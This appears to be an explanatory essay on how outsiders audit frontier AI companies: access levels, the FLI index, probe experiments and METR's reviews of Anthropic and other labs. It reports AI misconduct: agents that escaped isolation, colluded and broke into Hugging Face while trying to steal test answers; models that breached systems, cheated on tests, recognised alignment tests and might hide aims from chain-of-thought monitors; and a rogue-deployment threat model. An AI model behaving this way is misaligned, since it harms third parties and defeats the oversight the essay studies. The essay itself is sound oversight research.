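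The assumption that companies report truthfully can make the high grades too generous. When FLI published the index in July, an OpenAI model had already broken into the Medicare portal. The breach came after FLI's cut-off date, but a later cut-off would not have helped, because the public learned of the breach only in September. OpenAI may well deserve the reviewers' praise for its broad risk assessment, but they had no way to see how well its monitoring of internal models worked.

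FLI's own views also affect the scores. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it would be safe. A company could disclose everything about its models and still disagree with that policy. Companies also get credit under another indicator for answering FLI's survey.

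### What the survey replies added

FLI sent a 35-question survey to the companies on 20 April 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. The other four, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

The most useful replies are about the outsiders who test models before release. System cards often name these testers, but readers also need to know who pays them and who decides what they can publish.

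OpenAI put METR and the British and American government institutes on its lists of testers with no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependence on it. It left Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio off both lists, but said they had no governance ties to it. It gives all its outside testers free credits for using its models and does not regard these as a financial incentive. Google DeepMind said it pays outside testers for their time, regardless of their conclusions. A reader comparing two favourable reviews would want to know about any payment, although payment doesn't make a finding wrong.

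OpenAI also said that testers need its approval to publish results from the period before release, and that it has the final say over what appears in its system cards. Some findings stay internal. A reader who sees no criticism from a tester in a system card therefore can't conclude that the tester had none.

METR did not directly evaluate GPT-5.5. In another reply, OpenAI said that METR had limited capacity and was prioritizing a longer-term assessment of the company. Without this explanation, an outsider might have suspected that OpenAI had refused access or that METR had objected to the terms.

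FLI reports that OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal deployment. The outside tests finished only after "some period of broad internal use". This fact is uncomfortable for the company, and probably no one could have worked it out from the model's public behaviour.

Cumming (2025) wrote in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, FLI's announcement of its previous edition, that survey replies had given the public "critical new information". FLI has an interest in promoting its survey, and OpenAI had already described its approach to outside testing in a blog post. But the 2026 replies did put several companies' arrangements in one place. They still have the same weakness as a system card, because FLI cannot check them against contracts or internal records.

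### Advantages over inside access

Brundage and colleagues call assessments based on public information valuable but insufficient. Such information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its results apply more widely, or whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. Someone with access to internal records could investigate all of these, but some other things are easier for a person working from public sources.

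One use of public information is to compare companies. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. An evaluator working inside Anthropic might have explained in detail why Anthropic changed its policy, but would have needed the public documents to see that its competitors were doing the same. FLI also found that none of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of whether the flagship model it assessed helps people cause harm. Someone who looked at only one company might take the omission for that company's own choice.

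FLI kept 35 indicators from the previous edition, so it can also track companies over time. Meta rose from sixth to fourth between the two editions, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Two reviews of a company's internal records, done a year apart, may be harder to compare if the second contract covers different records.

Public evidence also lets other people repeat the work. Epoch AI offers its database of more than 3,200 AI systems as a free download. A reader who thinks 40% utilisation is too high can substitute 30% and see what changes. Epoch labels the compute figures it derived from benchmark scores, so that researchers studying how compute affects those scores can leave them out and avoid circular reasoning.

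FLI publishes its evidence and the survey replies too. A reader who doubts whether companies' plans for existential risk belong in the index can remove that subject and average the other five grades, and the top four companies stay in the same order. Readers can also catch mistakes, such as OpenAI's 2.28 appearing as a C in the index's main table but a C+ in the text of the results. They cannot fully reproduce the grading, because FLI keeps each reviewer's individual grades confidential, but they can examine much more of the reasoning than they could in a review based on non-public documents.

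Developers cannot prevent this kind of work by refusing to cooperate. Epoch did not need OpenAI's consent to estimate the compute behind GPT-4. xAI did not answer FLI's survey in 2026, but FLI still gave it an F.

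## What kinds of access are there, and what can each one establish?

An outsider can grade a company without its cooperation, but can check the records behind the company's claims only if the company grants access. That access can range from an early login to months of work inside the company's offices.

### From the public product to internal systems

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) adapts terms from software testing. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access. It adds some internal information to the model's outputs, such as the probability the model assigned to each token. White-box access includes the model's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and its gradients (which show how a small change would affect the output). It also lets the evaluator fine-tune the model (train it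 further). The paper adds the term "outside-the-box access" for the documents, code, data and test results that show how a company built and used a model.

Companies can grant access in smaller steps than these. For each step, the table lists a claim about the fictional model Heron that an evaluator could not test at the previous step.

| Access | Claim that becomes testable |
|---|---|
| Public product | Heron refuses to help customers break into a hospital's network |
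| Early black-box access | Heron already refused before Larkspur decided to release it |
| Version without safeguards | Heron could not break in even if its safeguards failed |
| Raw chain of thought | Heron was trying its best when it failed 13 of 20 hacking attempts |
| Fine-tuning | A thief with the weights could not make Heron a better hacker with a little extra training |
| White-box access | Heron does not register a user's politics, so it cannot tailor its answers to them |
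| Documents | Larkspur did not leave out a worse hacking result |
| Staff interviews | Staff follow the release policy even when a deadline is close |
| Internal systems | Heron has switched off the logging tool twice and no more |

Early access gives evaluators results while Larkspur can still delay the release, though it doesn't make their tests more powerful. When the public product refuses a request, evaluators can't be sure whether the model could have done what was asked. Testing a version without safeguards removes that doubt. If evaluators can also switch the classifiers on and off, they can measure how much each one contributes.

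The raw chain of thought helps explain a low score. If Heron wrote that it had recognised a test and would hold back, the evaluator would know that the score of 7 out of 20 understated its ability. The absence of such a remark proves less because, as Casper and colleagues note, the reasons language models give for an answer tend not to match how they reached it.

Fine-tuning shows whether a developer removed a dangerous ability or only trained the model not to use it. In several experiments that Casper and colleagues cite, training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures.

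Token probabilities, a form of grey-box access, help evaluators measure rare behaviour. If Heron gave a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 replies, an evaluator who asked 100 times would have about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). With the probabilities, the evaluator could calculate the chance of that answer even if it never appeared.

White-box access can support a claim that a model lacks some property. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model panders to users' political views. A black-box evaluator can only collect conversations and look for pandering, while a white-box evaluator can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably has no record of the user's politics to pander to.

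Documents, interviews and internal systems give an evaluator information about the company that white-box access to a model does not. An evaluator with all of Heron's weights would still not know what data Larkspur had used or which results it had withheld. The evaluator can get this information from documents, use interviews to learn whether staff do what the documents describe, and check both against system logs.

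### The case against relying on black-box tests

When Casper and colleagues published their paper in January 2024, publicly known outside reviews of leading models had mostly relied on black-box access. Some companies wanted to keep it that way. While lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Researchers were debating how much access evaluators need before the paper appeared, and later work often cites it for the case against relying on black-box tests.

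The paper's main argument is that black-box tests can prove that a failure exists but not that none does. Nobody can try every prompt, so the result depends on which prompts the evaluator thinks of. A company that knows the test prompts can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

White-box methods can search more systematically. Gradients show which changes to a prompt bring the model closer to a forbidden answer, so a program can find prompts that no person would think to write, including some that look like gibberish. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, by developing them on an open model, whose weights they had, and then using them on the closed models. The success of these attacks is good evidence for the method, but it also shows that evaluators can get some of the benefit without the closed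 model's weights.

Casper and colleagues were more cautious about methods for interpreting a model's internal activity. They called these methods imperfect and said that analyzing large models thoroughly remained an open challenge. An evaluator with full white-box access to Heron could therefore still be unable to prove that it has no hidden flaws.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argued that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such access carries less risk than deeper access and works regardless of the model's internal design. Cen and Alur also considered black-box results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice, though that guarantee looks weaker now that models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use. They did not settle when evaluators need stronger access, so their position is compatible with that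 of Casper and colleagues.

### Scales for access and for confidence

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access, information and time for outside evaluators, but doesn't say exactly what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes three Access Levels and matches each to a standard in the Code. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

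| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with versions from different points in training, versions without refusal training, raw chain of thought and switchable classifiers | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, sampling controls and classifier responses | Activations, gradients and full access to classifiers |
| Technical information | System prompt, topics included in or excluded from the training data, safeguards and their performance, statements about internal tests | Detailed test methods and tool settings | Detailed breakdown of training data, full internal test reports and transcripts |
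| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, where release depends on the results |
| Standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

Even AL1 would give outside evaluators much more time. It requires four working weeks, while evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. Extra documents are also less useful when evaluators don't have time to read them.

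Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly within reach for frontier developers. They consider AL3 more speculative because, as of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had piloted white-box access to a closed model. They based the levels on public accounts of past evaluations, so companies may have granted more access than was made public. The match with the Code is their interpretation, and the AI Office could read "appropriate" differently.

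The Access Levels describe what a company provides. In the same month, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident a reader can be in an evaluator's conclusion.

| Level | Typical time and access | Example of what it can establish | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; API access, chain of thought, limited documents | Tests found no sign that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Differences between written policy and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
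| AAL-2 | Months; grey-box access, internal records, interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release policy | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring systems or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
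| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | The company complied with an agreed limit, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways to evade detection | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They consider METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report one of the first audits at that level. Most evaluators at the end of 2025 had no more access than an ordinary user, so their work fell below AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could become feasible by mid-2026 with enough investment, but that AAL-3 and AAL-4 would take until at least 2027. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

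At AAL-1, evaluators accept most of what the company tells them without checking it, and they study only one system. An AAL-1 review of the public version of Heron could be correct and still miss a riskier version that Larkspur's staff use. At AAL-2, evaluators look at the company's practices more broadly and confirm that the tested model is the one on sale.

The two scales do not match exactly. AAL-1 includes access to logits (the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token), which Charnock and colleagues classify as grey-box access. Readers therefore learn more from a report that lists what the evaluator received than from one that gives only a level.

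### Trading access for data and computing power

Both scales are based on the assumption that stronger conclusions need deeper access. Earlier experiments gave mixed support for this. In an auditing game, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. But another study found that white-box lie detectors did only slightly better than black-box ones. Goyal, Cen and Ho cite both results in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (25 November 2026), where they measured whether an evaluator could make up for limited access with more data or computing power.

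They simulated evaluators with small neural networks called probes. Each probe received information from a target model and had to make a judgement, such as whether a reply was a lie. The researchers varied three resources:

- ℓ, access, from the model's output alone to the activations in all its hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output)
- n, data, the number of queries to the target model
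- p, compute, the number of parameters in the probe

For each combination, they recorded the best result:

P(ℓ, n, p) = the best score of any probe design with access ℓ, data n and compute p

A level curve joins all the combinations with the same score, like a contour line on a map. Suppose one such curve includes both of these points:

P(low ℓ, high n, p) = P(high ℓ, low n, p)

An evaluator could then replace access with data. If raising n leaves P unchanged, more data is no substitute.

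The main result is that the value of more access, relative to more queries, depends on the claim being tested. For fairness, the probe estimated the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries, with a reasonably large probe, reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense because the outputs already contain the information the evaluator needs.

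Another task was to catch a developer that secretly answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The score was the chance that the probe would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When the probe saw only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction, the result was

P(0, n, p) ≈ 0.5 for every n and p tested

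Scores rose only when the probe had deeper access to the model; more data and computing power made no difference. This supports Charnock and colleagues' view that evaluators often cannot replace one kind of access with another. For example, they expect hidden triggers for bad behaviour to be very hard to find with black-box access, even if the evaluator has the full training dataset.

Lie detection fell between these extremes. Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters and scored the probes the same way, but on lies instead of manipulated responses. The table shows average scores. The 0.73 is the 0.90 beside it minus the reported gain of about 0.17 from the extra transcripts.

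| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

In symbols, leaving out p:

P(none, 3,000) < P(one layer, 100) < P(one layer, 3,000)

An evaluator with 100 transcripts and access to one of the model's hidden layers did slightly better than one with 30 times as many transcripts and no access to hidden layers. The useful layer was the one closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. A company that refused full white-box access could therefore still help the evaluator a great deal by giving access to that one layer.

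However, the Mistral model, one of the four, did not fit this pattern. For that model, more data could make up for the missing layers, and deeper layers continued to help. A legal requirement based on tests of one model might therefore provide too much or too little access to another.

The scores are also high because the probes were tested on the same kind of lie they were trained on. Both sets of lies came from a part of the Liars' Bench dataset in which models lied because a prompt told them to. With full access and the most data, the average score was 0.99 on these lies but 0.67 on other types. When Meta's Llama model lied by changing an answer under pressure, the score was 0.49, about the same as guessing. More access or data sometimes lowered the scores on other types, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to the original lies. An evaluator investigating Heron would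 not know in advance what kind of deception to look for.

Evaluators cannot draw these curves for a closed model themselves, because the method requires every level of access and the correct answers. They would have to rely on results from open models, but three tasks are too few to show which claims about frontier models need deeper access.

### Protecting secrets during a review

Companies resist deeper access partly because an evaluator could leak their secrets or reconstruct them. For example, token probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's architecture. Several safeguards can reduce these risks, and each restricts the evaluator differently.

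The evaluator works under supervision in a secure room at the developer's offices and cannot take the weights away. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Brundage and colleagues point to the "clean rooms" that companies use during mergers. Selected staff can study the other company's confidential data there, but they stay out of decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

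A company can give an evaluator access to the whole model in a secure room. But the evaluator cannot see records that the company keeps elsewhere, or repeat the tests after leaving. To detect omissions, Brundage and colleagues suggest checking random samples of logs and accounting for how the company used its computing power.

An evaluator can also work remotely through an API, submitting an analysis for the company's servers to run on the model and receiving the results. In one proposed version, the evaluator first develops the analysis on a mock model and mock data. The real weights and data stay hidden, so an unexpected result is harder to investigate. The company must also block requests that would reveal enough to reconstruct the weights. In 2024, Casper and colleagues said that researchers had not yet worked out how to make such an interface both flexible and secure.

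Secure enclaves, which use hardware to encrypt data in a computer's memory, can protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's questions. In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), researchers from Google, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and three other organisations tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from the AILuminate benchmark. The evaluator could not see the model's weights or the code that ran it. Google could not see the questions, so it could not train the model on them, and the evaluator can use them again.

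The researchers believe they were the first to do this with one organisation's frontier-class model and another's private benchmark. But Google has much stronger models than Flash Lite, and Charnock and colleagues expect these tools will need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for very large computations.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would also prove that the test ran on the right model. Each side would learn only the final result. An evaluator could be sure that Heron had succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts, but could not read the 13 failed attempts to find out why they failed.

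Privacy-preserving queries let researchers study users' conversations without reading them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) describes a pilot with METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford. Each team chose its own questions and studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

A researcher writes a question, such as what task the user is working on, and Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample. Software groups similar answers, Claude writes a description of each group, and the system drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Anthropic's staff review the remaining groups, and the researcher then receives the descriptions and the number of conversations in each group.

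The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations, people gave Claude tasks with consequences for others or results that were hard to undo. METR's early results suggest that newer models save users more time. Outsiders could not have learned either finding from benchmarks, and public collections of chatbot conversations contain too much casual use to be a good substitute.

The method hides the conversations themselves, small groups of conversations, and descriptions of how users got round safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), staff redacted or removed groups that accounted for 3% to 4% of the conversations in each study, and told the researchers why. Anthropic also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because staff strongly suspected that its wording had produced misleading groups.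 The pilot excluded the Team and Enterprise plans and customers who use Claude through its API, so the results may not apply to the businesses and hospitals that use Claude.

Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. But the same protection makes mistakes hard to find, because nobody can compare Claude's answers with the conversations. If asked what went wrong, Claude will name a problem even when nothing did. In an earlier check, which covered only the topics of conversations, about 3% of conversations did not clearly match their group's description. Anthropic had not validated Claude's judgements about a model's behaviour or a user's feelings, and it warns researchers not to use the groups to measure how common a harm is.

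If Larkspur offered the same kind of access, researchers could learn roughly how many people ask Heron about drug doses. They could not reliably learn that Heron gets one answer in thirty wrong, because a model would have to grade the answers and nobody could check the grades. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially in future studies. That would protect users better but hide more of the rare events that matter most to safety researchers.

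## What have outside reviewers been shown, and did it change their conclusions?

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published reviews that drew on confidential information from Anthropic and, later, three other developers. METR usually accepted the company's overall conclusion about risk but often disputed the evidence for it. In one case, Anthropic's internal data changed METR staff's expectations about how much faster the company was improving its models.

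### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed sabotage risk, the risk that a model acts harmfully on its own initiative and so contributes to a later catastrophe. For example, a model could tamper with its successors' training data. The report concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not fully negligible. The published evidence included capability tests, observations of the models in use, and an alignment assessment, which checks whether a model's goals and behaviour match what its developer intended.

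METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic shared in confidence. METR read the unredacted report, a critique of it by an internal Anthropic team, and samples of data from earlier alignment tests. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in a test and that the chain of thought METR could read was the original text, not a summary.

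Anthropic first told METR that training had put only negligible pressure on the chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing about bad behaviour may learn to stop writing about it without changing the behaviour, so staff who monitor the text would miss it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report before publication and later described the problem in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. A reader of the first draft could not have caught the mistake, because the evidence was in Anthropic's training records.

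METR could not check every answer this well. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective compute had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. (Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods.) METR also planned to look for misstatements by interviewing employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, but it had interviewed only one volunteer when it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers.

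METR also assessed the redactions. Suppose Larkspur published a risk report on Heron with one line blacked out. Readers could not tell whether the line gave the number of chips or described a third occasion on which Heron had switched off the logging tool. An evaluator who had read both versions could at least tell readers what kind of information was missing. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred and that the hidden passages were mostly technical details about training. The only hidden passages that affected METR's assessment were those comparing Opus 4 with its predecessor and with Opus 4.1. METR asked Anthropic to summarise these comparisons, and the final report said more about both.

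Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a non-disclosure agreement and changed nothing. METR agreed that the risk was low. The number of significant issues listed in its review fell from six in an earlier draft to three in the final version, and the number of minor issues fell from 17 to nine. METR still thought Opus 4 could have bad aims without mentioning them in its chain of thought, but considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

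### Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic asked for a second review, this time of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR received the report on 11 February, sent back a draft review two weeks later, and received a revised report on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the revised version. Anthropic let METR read a draft of the internal critique and five passages that it had redacted from the public version. It also answered more than two dozen questions.

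The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions. METR thought publishing them would have some downside for Anthropic without adding much to public knowledge of the risk, although the company could have released part of one passage with little harm to itself.

Anthropic's private answers had more effect, and some were reassuring. Anthropic had scanned the model's simulated training tasks for any that rewarded the pursuit of power. METR learnt that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that staff had checked that these looked no worse than the rest. METR reduced its objection from significant to minor.

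Other answers weakened Anthropic's published case. The company had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It told METR privately, but did not say in the risk report, that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

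Anthropic had also argued that Opus 4.5's good behaviour was reassuring about Opus 4.6 because the two models were similar enough. After seeing confidential details of how training had changed, and the results of its own tests, METR thought the models might differ too much for the older one's behaviour to offer much reassurance.

METR could have made some of its most telling criticisms without inside access. The risk report said that none of 16 surveyed employees believed Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic's system card showed that five of them had first called this likely or already possible, then changed their answers after the company followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. In its own tests, METR also counted 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the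 two models in the same way.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its two major objections were that Opus 4.6 may have recognised some of the alignment tests as tests, and that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

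Six months later, Anthropic disclosed an incident that could have mattered to this review. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 attacked a real organisation's computer during a misconfigured test, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. The incident happened before the model's release, so METR's statement about public use was still correct. SC Media describes the attack as newly discovered in September, so Anthropic apparently did not know about it in March and probably could not have told METR, even confidentially.

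Anthropic also revised its report in response to the review. METR had only "mostly" agreed with the February version that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals. After the revision, METR agreed fully and dropped two significant issues and six minor ones.

Anthropic had more control over publication than METR wanted. It could require redactions, and METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor. Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review but did not. METR said it aimed to limit such control to redactions in future reviews.

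### The February 2026 report on automated research

METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed another part of Anthropic's risk reporting. The company had argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic supplied additional non-public material, and METR also used information from an earlier review.

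METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR considered the survey weak evidence because it had too few respondents, coarse questions and poor framing. Earlier METR research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to this kind of question. In its summary of the results, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

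METR also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI speeds up AI research considerably before it can do all of the work. Six months later, METR concluded that something like this was happening at Anthropic.

METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the necessary research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. The tests are good evidence, but the lack of public reports is weaker evidence about Anthropic's own laboratories, since the company could have kept such a success to itself.

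METR published both its original review and an update that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and it recommended reading the original. Readers can therefore see what was wrong with the report before Anthropic corrected it.

### Four companies in one report

In these three reviews, Anthropic wrote an argument and METR criticised it. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR instead chose the question, and asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

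Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about the models' abilities and rate of improvement, and about how staff used and monitored them. METR combined this with public sources and its own tests. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

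Tests of released models could not have answered this question, because it also depended on the permissions and monitoring inside each company.

METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could publish. The companies received the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. It also stated that the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise in the report.

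This statement is useful, but METR decided what was important. It acknowledged that companies had removed some interesting details supporting its main claims and that it did not mention every such removal. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions because it depends on good relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so customers cannot use the report to choose the safest one.

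Any company could also have left the project without METR saying so. Readers know only that four companies stayed. If a fifth had joined and then withdrawn after seeing its private report, the public version could look the same.

METR's findings on monitoring also drew on a separate project at Anthropic, which an Anthropic employee had proposed. METR's *Updates* describes it as three weeks of red-teaming, in which a METR employee looked for weaknesses in some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had done the same at OpenAI with a similar result. These two projects tested the safeguards themselves, whereas earlier reviews had mostly examined what a company wrote about its safeguards.

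### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR published its review of that section on 20 October, after Anthropic had made this change itself. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

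The section on automated research turned out to be more contentious. Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. On reaching it, the company plans to have much stronger protection against theft of its models and to monitor all of its AI development. The August report said that its models had not reached the threshold, and Anthropic invited METR to examine the claim, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

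METR's review ran from 12 August to 29 October. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included Anthropic's benchmark scores for internal models, training compute, efficiency improvements, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents. METR also conducted about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant data.

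On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR's main public evidence was Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

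Anthropic had already published a similar number. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer unreleased models. The earlier estimate lies well inside METR's confidence interval, so the new figure is a modest correction.

The unreleased models were more useful for ruling out another explanation, that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue this. METR could also see three stronger models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October, and their scores made a single jump much harder to believe. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists these as Models 2, 3 and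 4.

Internal data also allowed METR to ask what had caused the acceleration. It was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, with considerable uncertainty. If the contributions simply add up, and progress is now twice as fast as before, the calculation is:

AI's contribution = 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 0.8

AI alone would then have raised the rate from 1 to 1.8, just short of Anthropic's threshold of 2. With a total rate of 3, AI alone would have raised it to 2.6, well past the threshold, but with a total of 1.3, only to 1.24. Based on the report and Anthropic's policy, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company had already crossed the threshold. These numbers make that plausible but far from certain. Even if she is right, Anthropic's August claim may have been correct when the company made it, because it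 finished training two of the three models after publishing the report.

Inside information can also be misleading. In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into them and because individual productivity gains don't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

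METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. After seeing the data, they still disagreed, but most of those on the project now thought that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. This is the clearest example of access changing reviewers' minds, but the public can see less of the evidence that changed them than in any other review.

METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages. It was free to publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR could say that its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its opening statement, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German,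 METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his explanation that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He said that METR had reached its conclusions with complete independence, that many of them matched his own, and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

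Anthropic could still show the evidence to a second evaluator in confidence. METR wrote that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so another team could reasonably reach a different figure. thezvi wanted Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and several parties gave accounts of the attack that month. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

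Each company could see only part of what had happened. Hugging Face could examine its own servers for signs of what the intruder had done, but OpenAI held the agents' instructions, messages and chains of thought. Only OpenAI, or someone it gave access to those records, could study how the agents had organised themselves and what they had been trying to do.

OpenAI let in two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research. It gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones, a magazine whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The reviewers published their findings on 26 August.

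METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators thought the agents were trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring system worked, and secondarily to steal the answers.

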